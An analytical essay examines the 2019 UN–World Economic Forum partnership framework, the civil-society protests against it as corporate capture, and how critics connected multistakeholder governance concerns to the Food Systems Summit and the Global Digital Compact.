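# The 2019 UN–World Economic Forum Partnership as a Warning for the Global Digital Compact

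## What the UN and the World Economic Forum signed, and who objected

In June 2019 the United Nations and the World Economic Forum agreed to work together on the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the plan behind the UN's 17 development goals. They signed *The United Nations-World Economic Forum Strategic Partnership Framework for the 2030 Agenda* (the 2019 framework). By the end of September, more than 200 civil-society groups had asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to cancel it. They called it corporate capture, meaning that companies gain enough influence over a public body to make it serve their interests. Critics, many of them from the Global South, have since cited the episode as a warning about the Global Digital Compact.

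The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance that UN member states adopted in September 2024. It is separate from the UN Global Compact, a corporate-responsibility programme that Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, introduced at the World Economic Forum in 1999.

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit foundation in Geneva. Klaus Schwab, a German engineer and economist, founded it in 1971. According to Business Standard's *What is World Economic Forum?*, about 1,000 member companies fund it, most of them global enterprises. The Forum reported a record 973 partners in its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). It is best known for its January meeting in the Swiss resort of Davos, which drew nearly 3,000 people from more than 130 countries in 2026.

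Much of the dispute is about who decides. In multilateral decision-making, governments decide, each representing a state. In multistakeholder consultation, governments still decide, but companies, civil society and others advise them first. In multistakeholder governance, companies and other non-state participants share in the decision. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official and an early critic of the 2019 framework, gives two examples of the shift he fears in *They Call it Multistakeholderism. Where Does That Leave the UN?* One is the management of the internet, where governments have only an advisory role. The other is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which he describes as competing with the World Health Assembly to set health policy in developing countries. The 2019 framework uses the word "multi-stakeholder" four times without defining it, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether the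 drafters meant advice or shared decisions.

### The text of the 2019 framework

The UN gave the signing little publicity. Its spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, spent one sentence on it at the midday press briefing on 13 June, calling it a memorandum of understanding, according to the United Nations' *Noon briefing of 13 June 2019* (2019). Reporters asked about tankers in the Gulf, Ebola and Sudan, but not about the Forum, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*.

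That afternoon Amina Mohammed, the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, and Børge Brende, the Forum's president, signed the document while Guterres and Schwab looked on. Guterres's name is not on the signature page, although some later accounts describe him as a signatory.

The four-page document covers six areas: financing the 2030 Agenda, climate change, health, digital cooperation, gender equality, and education and skills. Most of the language is noncommittal. On finance, the two organisations would build "a shared understanding of sustainable investing" and look for ways to raise long-term investment, especially in small island states and the least developed countries. On climate, they would seek public pledges from companies to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, especially in heavy industry and transport. The health paragraph deals with universal coverage and threats such as antimicrobial resistance,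 and the gender paragraph deals with equal pay and women's part in decision-making. The education paragraph is mostly about skills for a changing labour market, but it also contains the document's only mention of AI, a proposal to "integrate AI in education".

The digital clause is a single sentence. The UN and the Forum, working together "to meet the needs of the Fourth Industrial Revolution" (Schwab's phrase for the current wave of technology), would seek to advance "global analysis, dialogue and standards for digital governance and digital inclusiveness". They would also promote public-private partnerships for retraining workers. Joint analysis and dialogue are ordinary, but standards have to be written and adopted, and the clause does not specify who would do either. Its wording allows for consultation, in which companies offer advice and governments then adopt the standards. It also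 allows for something much closer to multistakeholder governance, in which UN officials and the Forum's members settle the standards between themselves.

The practical steps are more concrete:

- The Secretary-General receives an invitation to give a keynote at Davos.
- The Deputy Secretary-General and the heads of UN agencies and regional commissions receive invitations to the Forum's regional meetings, its Annual Meeting of the New Champions and its Sustainable Development Impact Summit.
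- The UN reviews "the possibility to connect" its Resident Coordinators, who lead its work in each country, with local hubs of the Global Shapers Community, the Forum's youth network.
- Each side uses its communications channels to publicise the six areas.
- The leaders of both organisations meet once a year to review the partnership, and technical teams meet in parallel.

A looser provision allows the UN and the Forum to consult each other on "additional issues of mutual interest". Under the closing paragraph, the framework "is not intended to be legally binding", the parties may amend it at any time, and each will bear its own costs. The framework has no expiry date and no procedure for ending it.

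All of the invitations in the document are for UN officials to attend the Forum's events. It gives the Forum and its members no formal power at the UN, such as a seat, a vote or an office. Regular private time with the heads of UN agencies is still valuable to a company, and the critics' case depends on what that access leads to.

### What the first critics noticed

About a week after the signing, the Transnational Institute, a research and campaigning organisation in Amsterdam, published a critique titled *UN signs deal with Davos that threatens democratic principles*. Gleckman's article *How the United Nations is quietly being turned into a public-private partnership* appeared on the website openDemocracy; the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2019) dates it to 2 July. Both pieces describe the signing as a marriage. Both also omit digital cooperation from the fields of cooperation,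 which they list as "education, women, financing, climate change, and health", and Gleckman later refers to "the five fields".

Both texts give the same list in the same order, with the same metaphor, which suggests a shared draft, so this is probably one oversight printed twice. The information was available. The Forum's announcement on the day of the signing, World Economic Forum (2019), listed digital cooperation among the six areas and repeated the phrase about standards. A late July news report carried by IPS (2019) also named all six, without commenting on the digital one.

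The early critiques contain other slips. The Transnational Institute wrote that the memorandum "commits" the Secretary-General to a Davos keynote, but the text only provides for an invitation, as Gleckman correctly reported. The institute also wrote that the memorandum "encourages" the UN's country representatives to work with the Forum's national hubs, but the UN had promised only to look into the idea. Gleckman was closer, writing that they would "explore ways" to work together. Neither piece mentions that the hubs belong to a youth network. Gleckman also claimed that the document bars the Forum from giving money to the UN. The clause he seems to have had in mind only requires each side to pay its own costs of carrying out the framework.

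Their main complaints still hold after these corrections. Gleckman pointed out that Guterres could have asked the member states to approve the draft but went ahead without them. Both critiques argued that the framework narrowed goals that governments had negotiated. The finance paragraph, for instance, has nothing on tax avoidance, and the climate paragraph has company pledges for 2050, whereas the critics wanted action by 2030. Their education example is weaker. They accused the drafters of reducing the UN's goal of "inclusive and equitable quality education" to job training, but the education paragraph opens with reducing inequality and promoting inclusion and then turns to the labour market.

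By late August the agreement had become a common example among people who follow corporate influence at the UN. Global Policy Forum's *UN Monitor #06* (2019) cited both the agreement and a business forum, held on UN premises during part of that September's development summit, as signs of how much weight the UN now gave to business partnerships.

### The open letter of September 2019

On 25 September, civil-society groups released an open letter to Guterres protesting against the partnership. FIAN International, which campaigns for the right to food, started the initiative, and the Transnational Institute was among the main organisers. The signatories included ActionAid, Friends of the Earth International, Attac France and Uganda's Initiative for Social and Economic Rights.

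The objectors demanded that Guterres terminate the agreement. In the text hosted by the Transnational Institute, they argued that it would give transnational corporations "preferential and deferential access to the UN System" and permanently tie the UN's name to companies that had caused or worsened the crises it exists to address. They warned that corporate leaders would become "whisper advisors" to the heads of UN departments, privately promoting profitable solutions. They called the agreement fundamentally at odds with the UN Charter. They also linked it to the Forum's 2010 proposal that intergovernmental bodies be only one component of global governance, and argued that multistakeholder arrangements would eventually replace decisions by states.

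Besides cancellation, the groups called in their letter for public consultations with the communities that UN policy affects most, for conflict-of-interest rules across the whole UN system, and for keeping businesses whose activities conflict with UN goals away from intergovernmental bodies and the Secretariat. They sent copies to the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council and to the chair of the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, and asked that all governments receive the letter as an official document.

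The letter offers little evidence that the 2019 framework itself caused harm. Its two specific examples are corporate interference in talks on a treaty to regulate business, and financial threats over a UN database of companies active in Israeli settlements. Both are about company pressure on the UN in general. The framework was three months old, so the signatories could hardly have shown its effects and were predicting them instead.

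The letter also doesn't address digital policy. Its accusations concern agribusiness, oil and gas, pharmaceuticals, mining and arms, and it doesn't mention technology companies or the clause on digital governance standards. Citing the 2019 protest as an early objection to company influence over digital rules therefore attributes a later concern to it.

Published counts of the signatures on the letter range from "over 200" to "more than 400", mostly because they were made at different times and partly because they counted different things. Common Dreams' *200+ Groups Denounce UN-WEF Agreement That Entrenches Corporate Interests*, written in the week of the release, has the lowest figure. The organisers' first press release, on the website of the women's environmental network WECF, gives 240 organisations and 40 international networks. ESCR-Net's *Corporate Capture of Global Governance* reprints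 that release below its own count of 289 organisations and 27 individuals. The release's 240 organisations and 40 networks add up to 280, and a few late signatures would account for the other nine. Third World Economics reprinted the letter with a count of "over 250", which fits the same period.

The letter stayed open for signature. In January 2020, when Davos next met, the organisers claimed more than 400 organisations and 40 networks in a new release, which Baby Milk Action carried. The Transnational Institute's page also gives a figure of more than 400. The differing figures therefore reflect a single total that grew over about four months. The number of organisations rose by two thirds while the number of networks stayed the same, so the 40 appears to have been carried over from the first release. All the figures seem to come from the organisers, and none of the published versions explains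 whether a network and its member groups could both count.

### The case for the partnership, and what became of it

On the day of the signing, the World Economic Forum said that the drafters had started from a map of existing joint work between UN bodies and the Forum, and aimed to make it more strategic and better coordinated. Guterres said that day that the framework was "rooted in UN norms and values" and "underscores the invaluable role of the private sector", while Schwab spoke of building "a more prosperous and equitable future".

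The partnership grew out of a practical worry that the development goals were going badly, as Guterres was saying in public. That summer, IPS cited an independent study that found half the world's countries were off track to end extreme poverty, and presented the partnership as one "controversial and much-debated" response. Gleckman also suspected a political motive. With the Trump administration hostile to the UN and its budget under threat, Guterres may have been looking for powerful allies.

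Stephen Browne, who spent more than 30 years in the UN's development system, raised a doubt that addresses the official case more directly than the open letter does. He granted that earlier work with business had done the UN some good, for instance by making it better known among companies. But he objected that the UN treats partnerships as desirable in themselves and has never rigorously checked whether they add anything. The 2019 framework is open to the same criticism. It provides for a yearly review and refers to "a strong mechanism" for learning and accountability, but it contains no measure for judging whether the partnership has succeeded.

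Neither the UN nor the Forum appears to have published a reply to the open letter. There is also no public sign, up to late 2026, that they renewed, amended or ended the framework. It has no expiry date, so it probably remains formally in place, although a non-binding document can also fall out of use without an announcement.

Some of the activities the framework describes have continued. Guterres gave a special address at Davos in January 2024 on climate change, AI and reform of international institutions (World Economic Forum, 2024). He returned in 2025 and was due to speak in January 2026, but a "bad cold" kept him away, according to Geneva Solutions. The Forum still runs a development gathering in New York, now called the Sustainable Development Impact Meetings. *WEF looks to advance progress on planet, technology and investment* (Gibson, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people attended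 in 2026. None of this shows that the framework is having any effect, since Guterres had also spoken at Davos in January 2019, five months before it was signed.

Alois Zwinggi has since replaced Brende as the Forum's president, and Laurence Fink and André Hoffmann now co-chair its board. Neither the preface nor the institutional framework chapter of the Forum's 2025–2026 annual report mentions the 2019 agreement. At Davos in January 2025, Guterres said the UN was working through the Compact with governments, industry and civil society to make AI benefit everyone, according to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in Switzerland, 20-24 January*.

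## How a partnership could give companies influence over UN decisions

Critics suggest four ways that access to UN officials, through events such as Davos, could become influence over UN decisions. Company leaders could use their time with officials to get a hearing that other people don't. Joint projects could narrow governments' agreed goals to the parts that suit business. Companies could move from advising to making decisions. Or governments could leave the funding and practical work to companies, which would then choose what gets done. Critics tend to call all four "capture", although the evidence for them varies a lot.

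### The Global Redesign Initiative

Critics think the 2019 framework carries out an older plan. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Forum ran a project called the Global Redesign Initiative and published its 600-page report in 2010. According to Gleckman's *Multistakeholderism* (2023), the project involved 1,200 people over a year and a half, and three developing oil countries paid part of the cost.

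The Argentine researchers Inda and Russo summarise the report in *La diplomacia corporativa del Foro Económico Mundial* (2025), their study of how the Forum built its UN partnership. The Forum argued that power had spread across too many states for universal agreements to work well, and that talks on climate and Security Council reform had stalled. It proposed bringing companies and other non-state groups into coalitions alongside governments. On the environment, it preferred mostly public-private schemes, outside binding treaties if necessary. In a passage that Gleckman reprints, the Forum described intergovernmental institutions as a "core, but not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial, component" of a wider system.

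In his 2019 openDemocracy article, Gleckman wrote that the new agreement had formalised this idea. In 2023 he went further, writing that the Forum signed it "to move forward with this plan". The framework does not mention the Global Redesign Initiative, so the link between them is an inference from their shared author and vocabulary. These similarities are decent evidence of what the Forum wanted, but the text the UN signed in 2019 contains nothing about demoting governments.

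### Gleckman's six challenges

Gleckman wrote the 2023 paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, and the Transnational Institute. He argues that multistakeholder governance presents developing countries with six problems:

- It erodes sovereignty. A government becomes one "stakeholder" among many, and companies can walk out of an arrangement while the state keeps its legal obligations.
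- It outsources global governance, as when the head of a UN body asks a mixed group of companies and others to lead on a subject.
- It weakens accountability and trust. The groups meet in private, and members who supposedly represent "the UN" or "civil society" often have no mandate and report to nobody.
- It moves the work of meeting global goals from the governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to companies based in those countries.
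- It narrows policy to options that earn a commercial return or leave the present form of globalisation alone.
- It corrupts diplomatic language, because "stakeholder" hides the difference between a state and a company. In the 39-page concluding statement of a 2022 UN forum on the development goals, Gleckman counted 22 uses of "stakeholder" and three of "citizen".

The paper reprints the 2019 framework in full and lists the Compact among nine multistakeholder bodies and activities that Guterres proposed in *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 reform plan. Gleckman connects the two through the Global Redesign Initiative, whose main recommendations he finds reflected in several UN documents, including Guterres's policy brief on the Compact. He doesn't argue that the framework shaped the Compact. The parallel passages he prints come from a proposal to reopen the UN's Trusteeship Council as a multistakeholder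 body and from an advisory board's report, and neither passage is about digital policy. He was writing a year before governments adopted the Compact, so he could only judge proposals.

### Access to UN leaders

Access would give companies influence only if they got a hearing that their opponents lacked, they asked for something, and officials acted differently as a result. The first condition is the easiest to show. Inda and Russo describe an informal gathering of world economic leaders that the Forum opened to senior UN officials in 1982. It ran until 2003, in private and without public records. In 2012 Josette Sheeran finished her term as head of the UN's World Food Programme and became a vice-chair of the Forum.

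Inda and Russo also claim that the 2019 signing led to a significant increase in joint activity. They support this with a list of projects but don't count how many there were before the signing, and their own history describes many earlier ones. The first project on the list is a COVID-19 platform that they date to 2019, before the pandemic.

Gleckman argued in 2019 that civil society, academics, religious leaders and young people had no similar institutional home at the UN. His 2023 paper undercuts this by describing the consultative role that the UN Charter gives non-governmental organisations, and the "Major Groups" system, which has given women, young people, trade unions and farmers a recognised place since 1992. A yearly meeting with the UN's leadership is probably worth more than either. Still, neither Gleckman nor Inda and Russo give an example of a UN decision that changed because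 a company asked for something at a Forum meeting.

Gleckman divides the history of corporate lobbying at the UN into phases and places direct access to officials in the 1990s. Companies then turned to multistakeholder bodies because access alone had disappointed them. Yet much of the 2019 framework fits the earlier phase, because its most concrete provisions are invitations to meetings.

### Narrowing the agenda

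A narrower text matters only if it changes where money and effort go. In his 2019 complaints about the finance, climate and education paragraphs, Gleckman discussed only the text. His 2023 example of the practical effect is Sustainable Energy for All, a partnership that Ban Ki-moon ran from his own office when he was Secretary-General. Governments had promised "affordable, reliable, sustainable, and modern energy for all". According to Gleckman, the partnership was set up shortly afterwards and dropped "affordable".

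Ban created the partnership in September 2011, four years before governments adopted the development goals, according to *The Great Takeover* (Manahan and Kumar, 2021). Its original aim was universal access to modern energy services, with no mention of price. So the partnership can't have deleted the word "affordable" from the governments' goal when it was founded. If anything, governments went beyond the partnership's wording when they wrote their own goal.

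Inda and Russo give a better example, reporting that the UN Development Programme has relied on the Forum's Global Competitiveness Index to measure how digitally mature countries are. The index mixes official data with surveys of business executives. An index like this can narrow an agenda without anyone lobbying for it, because governments that want a better score will work on whatever it measures. The study doesn't examine whether any government changed its policy for this reason.

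Gleckman also imagines two circles, one for everything companies do in a sector and one for everything a global goal requires. If the circles overlap by a quarter, three quarters of the need goes unmet. This is right, and a useful answer to talk of "win-win" partnerships. He adds that the other three quarters of business activity would probably work against the goal, but that doesn't follow, because much of it could be irrelevant to the goal.

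### From advising to deciding

The critics' argument requires more than companies taking part in discussions. Governments would also have to hand over a decision, or treat a decision made by a mixed body of governments and companies as settled.

COVAX, the scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, is Gleckman's strongest case. Multistakeholder health organisations and parts of the vaccine industry helped run it, and the World Health Organization (WHO) was both a leader and support staff. He argues that WHO had little choice but to supply vaccines this way, and its director-general never asked the World Health Assembly, where governments sit, to approve the arrangement. Governments did lose some control in this case, but it happened during an emergency, when most of them were eager for vaccines.

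Gleckman's paper also contains a counterexample, in which developing countries objected to a multi-stakeholder format and got their way. In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres proposed a "high-level, multi-stakeholder" Summit of the Future for 2023. Leaders of the G77 and China told him that the General Assembly should lead any such planning. UN documents then began calling the summit a multilateral event, and it moved to September 2024. Gleckman's source is an interview with a G77 ambassador, so this is one side's version, but the changes of label and date are public.

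Taggart and Abraham (2023), in *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, conduct a wider survey covering sustainable development, the internet and finance, and similarly conclude that the multistakeholder model is unlikely to replace decision-making between states. They argue that dominant groups use multistakeholder arrangements to bring reluctant participants on board while advancing the power of Northern states and companies, but they find that powerful Southern states resist.

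### Who pays and who delivers

Most rich countries have long missed their target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Gleckman argues that partnerships give them an excuse for this, because companies might supply trillions where aid budgets supply billions. The 2015 development goals call for such partnerships, but governments did not require the partnerships to report on their progress. There is also no agreed definition of which corporate money counts as development support, and an investment whose profits later go back to headquarters is not the same as a grant.

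The worry about missing money is reasonable, but the evidence that companies have taken over the funding is weaker. By Gleckman's own figure, governments provided more than three quarters of COVAX's initial funding. Manahan and Kumar found that businesses and philanthropies made up 54 per cent of the funders of the initiatives they studied, but that figure counts small and large donors equally. They also found that the G7 governments helped fund 42 per cent of the initiatives. In these cases governments still pay a large share but have less say over the spending, which is a somewhat different complaint. The 2019 framework itself moved no money.

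### What the 2021 mapping counted

*The Great Takeover* is the critics' main attempt to quantify corporate influence. Manahan and Kumar wrote it for the Transnational Institute and Friends of the Earth International, and they describe the 2019 framework as a further step in corporate capture. They catalogued 103 global initiatives from 2000 to 2021 in food and agriculture, health, education, the internet, and climate and the environment. Each initiative had to include at least two categories of participant and either call itself multistakeholder or be recommended by the researchers' informants. Those informants were mostly critics, and the researchers say they didn't seek out people who take part in the initiatives.

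Of the 434 participants identified in the governing bodies, 33 per cent came from business, 15 per cent from academic and research institutions and 12 per cent from international NGOs. The World Bank sat on 27 governing bodies, more than any other participant. Executives from the Forum or the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a corporate association, sat on 14. Only ten organisations represented affected communities or trade unions. The number of internet initiatives grew from four in the first decade to 14 in the second, while the number in food and agriculture fell from 17 to nine.

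These figures show who has a seat, but they don't measure influence. The World Bank, with 27 seats, counts once among the 434, the same as a company with one seat. The researchers also decided which members were influential. For boards of more than 20, they normally recorded only the chair and vice-chair, but they made an exception for initiatives backed by the Gates Foundation, on which they had extra information from civil-society experts. They didn't study what any of the initiatives achieved. Measuring influence would require comparing what governments and companies each wanted before particular decisions with what was decided. Manahan and Kumar leave the effects of these bodies to future research, yet they also write that corporations and large foundations have "hijacked" global governance, a claim their data can't support.

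### The Food Systems Summit as a test case

On World Food Day in October 2019, four months after the signing, Guterres announced a UN Food Systems Summit to the Committee on World Food Security, the main intergovernmental body on food policy. *UN Food Systems Summit 2021* (Canfield, Anderson and McMichael, 2021) reports that the news surprised many in the room because the committee hadn't asked for a summit, and that Guterres mentioned the Forum and the UN's food agencies in Rome as partners.

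The critics objected partly because he had bypassed the committee. Governments reformed it in 2009 so that small farmers' movements, Indigenous peoples and companies could help set its agenda and negotiate recommendations, while states kept the vote. Global Issues' *Beware UN Food Systems Summit Trojan Horse* (2021) calls the committee a model of multistakeholder engagement within the UN. So the critics were defending one kind of multistakeholder consultation against another they trusted less.

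In 2020, 148 groups called on the UN to revoke the 2019 framework, warning that the Forum's part in the summit would mean the "corporate hijacking" of the event. They argued that the Forum would use the summit to promote the kind of globalisation it had always favoured, and would sidestep inequality and corporate monopoly as causes of hunger. The People's Coalition on Food Sovereignty, a movement of small food producers, started the statement. The news site Scoop lists the signatories as 102 national organisations, 31 local groups and 15 regional or international bodies. Nearly all came from the Global South. The usual figure of 28 countries is slightly too high because it counts the Indian state of Manipur and the Malaysian state of Sabah as separate countries. The Global Network for the Right to Food and Nutrition reported a separate protest that the 2019 agreement "casts a cloud on the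 integrity" of the UN.

Some of what they feared happened. Guterres appointed Agnes Kalibata, president of the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, as his special envoy. Many farmers' groups accuse the alliance of promoting corporate agriculture. More than 550 organisations wrote to him about the appointment and about corporate lobbying. The BMJ's *UN food systems summit leaders must not remain silent* (2021) reports that the preparatory meeting in July 2021 included sessions with food companies and with organisations representing the tobacco and alcohol industries. DeSmog's *Flagship UN Food Systems Summit Accused* reports that Nestlé, Unilever, Bayer and the chemicals firm FMC promoted "solutions" they were well placed to sell, such as precision agriculture. This is the best evidence for the narrowing argument, although promoting a product at a summit does not mean governments will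 adopt it.

The organisers don't appear to have answered the 148 groups directly. They argued generally that the event was open to everyone. They billed it as both a "People's Summit" and a "solutions summit", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, and held it online in September 2021.

The Forum's exact role is less clear. *How to protect global food policy from corporate capture*, an opinion piece in Devex, cites early documents as showing that the Forum was helping to organise the summit. Focus on the Global South (2021) lists the summit among five food initiatives in which the Forum and the World Business Council chaired or sat on governing bodies. But the secretariat was inside the UN, and Amina Mohammed, the Deputy Secretary-General who had signed the 2019 framework, led the advisory committee. The Forum was still involved four years later. A draft programme from the UN Food Systems Hub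 for the 2025 follow-up meeting lists it as moderator of a panel on agricultural technology, with a Bayer executive as a provisional speaker.

The 2019 framework may have made it easier for Guterres to invite the Forum, but the summit could well have looked much the same without it. Food isn't one of the framework's six areas, although the clause on other issues of mutual interest could cover it. Critics rely mostly on the timing, and the four-month gap is suggestive. But the Forum had been working with UN agencies on food security for years, and Guterres could have invited it without a memorandum. Records of the yearly leadership meetings might show how much the framework mattered, but they haven't been published.

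The summit's aftermath matters more to the argument about corporate influence over decisions. Gleckman quotes a report by the campaign group FIAN that national governments have no role in governing the hub that follows up on the summit. Mohammed and the leaders of the UN's food agency also tried to have the summit's results written into decisions of the agency's council. That would have given official standing to the results of a partly corporate process. It would also have required the consent of the governments on the council, several of which were already complaining about the role of senior UN staff.

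### Replies to the capture argument

The framework gave the Forum no vote, which is a good answer to anyone who claims that companies now make UN decisions, but a weaker answer to the other arguments. Manahan and Kumar, drawing on the political scientists Clapp and Fuchs, distinguish three kinds of influence: lobbying, the economic weight that lets companies reward or punish countries, and the ability to define what the problem is. None of these requires a vote. Influence over how people define a problem is also very hard to observe, so critics can always allege it without defenders being able to fully disprove it.

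A second reply is that the UN's ties with business began long before 2019. Inda and Russo report that the Forum signed its first cooperation agreement with a UN body in 1975, and in 2006 Annan recalled that his pact with business had shocked many of his colleagues as much as a pact with the Devil would have. This history weakens the case for treating the framework as the turning point. It doesn't help the UN much, though, because Inda and Russo see the framework as the latest formal step in a five-decade strategy by the Forum. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure the impact of particular initiatives.

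The most serious reply is that the UN can't meet its goals without private money and expertise. Ban argued in 2012 that a green economy needed investment and technology that only partnerships with companies could bring. Governments largely agreed. They wrote partnerships into the 2015 development goals, and the General Assembly passed a resolution encouraging them in 2018, so it is hard to argue that UN officials forced the idea on unwilling states. Even Manahan and Kumar accept that multistakeholder processes can be democratic under conditions such as clear rules, good faith and enough power on every side to block a bad result, though they think these conditions are rare.

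But needing companies' money doesn't explain why governments had no say over the terms. Gleckman proposes that the Secretary-General submit every memorandum with a multistakeholder group to member states for approval. A government could support that and still want as much private investment as the UN can get.

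## How critics applied the warning to the Global Digital Compact

The work that led to the Compact began almost a year before the UN and the Forum signed the 2019 framework. In July 2018 Guterres set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The panel gave him its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019, three days before the signing. "Digital cooperation" was also one of the framework's six areas, so UN officials probably had the same programme in mind for both. There is no public sign that the Forum shaped the panel's report.

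The panel sketched three possible systems for governing digital technology worldwide. One, "Internet Governance Forum Plus", reopened an old argument. At the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in 2003 and 2005, governments had agreed on two separate processes. The Internet Governance Forum would be a yearly discussion, open to companies, civil society and engineers, with no power to make decisions. "Enhanced cooperation" would let governments develop international policy on the internet. The forum began meeting in 2006, but enhanced cooperation never started. Two UN working groups failed to agree on a design for it between 2014 and 2018.

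*The Global Digital Compact*, a South Centre paper by Correa, Danish and colleagues (2023), reports that developed countries have historically argued that a body made up only of governments would lead to censorship, while most developing countries think the multistakeholder model gives private lobbyists more influence at the public's expense.

In his 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, Guterres backed a new high-level body attached to the Internet Governance Forum. A year later, in *Our Common Agenda*, he proposed the Compact, a set of "shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". He gave the details in a policy brief in May 2023. Rwanda and Sweden led the early talks, and Zambia later took Rwanda's place. Governments adopted the Compact by consensus in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future.

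### The March 2021 letter

Sixteen organisations wrote to Guterres on 8 March 2021, asking him to shelve the high-level body and warning of "a Big Tech led body for Global Governance of Big Tech". More than 170 groups had endorsed the letter by the next day, according to ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance*, which reprints it in full.

The signatories first objected that company and government nominees would sit as equals. They accepted this on the committee that plans the Internet Governance Forum's yearly programme, but not on a body with a role in policy. Whether the new body would have had such a role is debatable. Under the Roadmap it would "address urgent issues" and pass recommendations to "the appropriate normative and decision-making forum", so on paper another body would decide. The signatories replied that the UN had no intergovernmental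 body for internet policy, so people would treat the new body's recommendations as the global norm. This is a good argument, and the panel's report supports it. The panel had wanted the body to "incubate policies and norms" and to convene interested parties to draft proposals wherever it found a gap in regulation.

The second objection, about money, is weaker. The signatories wrote that the body would rely largely on private funding and that the main proposal for it linked a seat to financial support. Their evidence, in an annex, is a working group's statement that senior members would "probably" have more incentive to fund the secretariat, "without making this a requirement at all". That wording rules out a formal price for a seat, but a body that hopes its richer members will pay still has a problem. The panel had also named governments first among the possible contributors, and the signatories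 admitted they could find no document explaining the fundraising plan. *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans*, a campaign page by the Indian research and advocacy group IT for Change, more cautiously described "strong hints" of a "pay to play" model.

The signatories did connect the plan to the World Economic Forum, but through its Global Redesign Initiative and 2020 "Great Reset" programme. They quoted a guide from the University of Massachusetts Boston, where Gleckman is a senior fellow. According to the guide, the Forum had wanted to build multistakeholder institutions first for problems with "an online dimension", then make them the default as more problems moved online.

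These critics didn't mention the 2019 framework. This is odd, because FIAN International and the Transnational Institute, which had organised the 2019 protest, were among the first signatories. The framework, which the UN had signed and which included a clause on standards for digital governance, would have been better evidence than a 2010 report the UN hadn't signed. Campaigners probably still hadn't noticed the clause or didn't think it important.

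Other civil-society groups supported the Roadmap. In an October 2020 letter published by APC, a network of digital-rights organisations, they congratulated Guterres and promised to help carry it out.

Guterres went ahead with a version of the proposal, the Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel. In November 2021 Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change and Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech asked him to reverse the decision. They were unlikely allies, since Mueller's group has long supported private-sector-led management of the internet's address system. In his covering note, Singh summarised their argument that the panel would weaken the Forum. In a later message, *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel* (2021), he claimed that an overwhelming number of responses to the UN's own consultation had opposed such a structure. Singh was campaigning against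 the panel, but he could quote the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, as "not convinced" that a new body was necessary.

UN News (2022) reported the appointment of ten members that August, from government, business, civil society and the technical community. They included Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer and Google executive, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel soon wanted a larger role for its parent body, the Internet Governance Forum. Speaking for the panel in *Opening statement at IGF Leadership Panel press conference*, Cerf (2023) called the forum "the best vehicle" for considering the Compact and wanted it to become "more output oriented". The 2021 signatories had predicted this kind of expansion, though asking for a bigger role falls far short of setting global norms.

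### The case against a multistakeholder route

Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change made the fullest argument about the Compact itself in *Global Digital Compact*, a 2023 paper for Global Policy Forum. They argued that open consultation would "entrench the elite capture of the digital governance agenda". Companies come to such consultations with more resources and a direct financial interest in the outcome, and a process that gives everyone equal standing can't correct for either. Gurumurthy and Chami wanted UN member states to make the decisions in a transparent process, with a formal way for the public to help set the agenda. They accepted a multistakeholder advisory body on AI as long as binding rules accompanied it.

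Their four main demands were public money for digital infrastructure in the Global South, international control of the internet's core resources, binding rules on data, and human-rights law that could hold technology companies to account. In discussing data, they explain why they distrust partnerships even when the product is free, using the example of MOSIP, an open-source digital identity system that several African governments have considered or adopted. They write that multinational firms used it to win government customers, while African technology companies gained little. They argue that a shared resource without rules on access tends to benefit whoever already has the most computing power and staff.

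They point out that official development finance drew in about $50 billion a year of private money between 2018 and 2020, of which only $0.7 billion went to information and communications technology. This figure understates private investment, because telecoms companies also build networks without help from aid agencies. A 2024 article on Bot Populi, a digital-justice website, cites industry research showing that 5 per cent of the world's people lived outside mobile broadband coverage in 2023, while 38 per cent had coverage but didn't use it. Companies had therefore built most of the networks, and the stronger case for public money is that many people can't afford to use them.

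IT for Change also objected to the follow-up arrangements in Guterres's 2023 policy brief. He proposed a Digital Cooperation Forum in which governments, companies and civil society would review progress on the Compact. He cited as a precedent the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments, employers and unions sit together. Gurumurthy, Chami and three colleagues replied on Bot Populi that the ILO has a constitution and rules on how members nominate representatives. The brief didn't explain who would choose the companies or civil-society groups, or whom they would answer to.

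The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition whose members include IT for Change, the Transnational Institute, Third World Network and Oxfam International, turned these arguments into a long list of demands. In *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, the coalition asked governments to "unequivocally reject" the model in which companies and states have equal footing. It also wanted:

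- a Digital Development Tax on dominant technology companies, to pay for public infrastructure in developing countries
- a binding framework on digital human rights, including areas where nobody may trade in data
- a separate mechanism for enhanced cooperation, as WSIS had promised
- international legal status, like that of the Red Cross, for ICANN, the California-based organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses
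- binding international standards for network technologies, through an expanded telecommunications treaty.

### Who named the 2019 framework

None of these texts on the Compact mentions the 2019 framework. Gurumurthy and Chami cite Manahan and Kumar's 2021 mapping, which discusses the framework, but they cite it only for its findings on multistakeholder bodies. An earlier essay on Bot Populi criticises the choice of Gates and Ma as co-chairs and attacks "stakeholder capitalism", the Forum's idea that companies should serve society as well as shareholders, but it doesn't mention the framework either.

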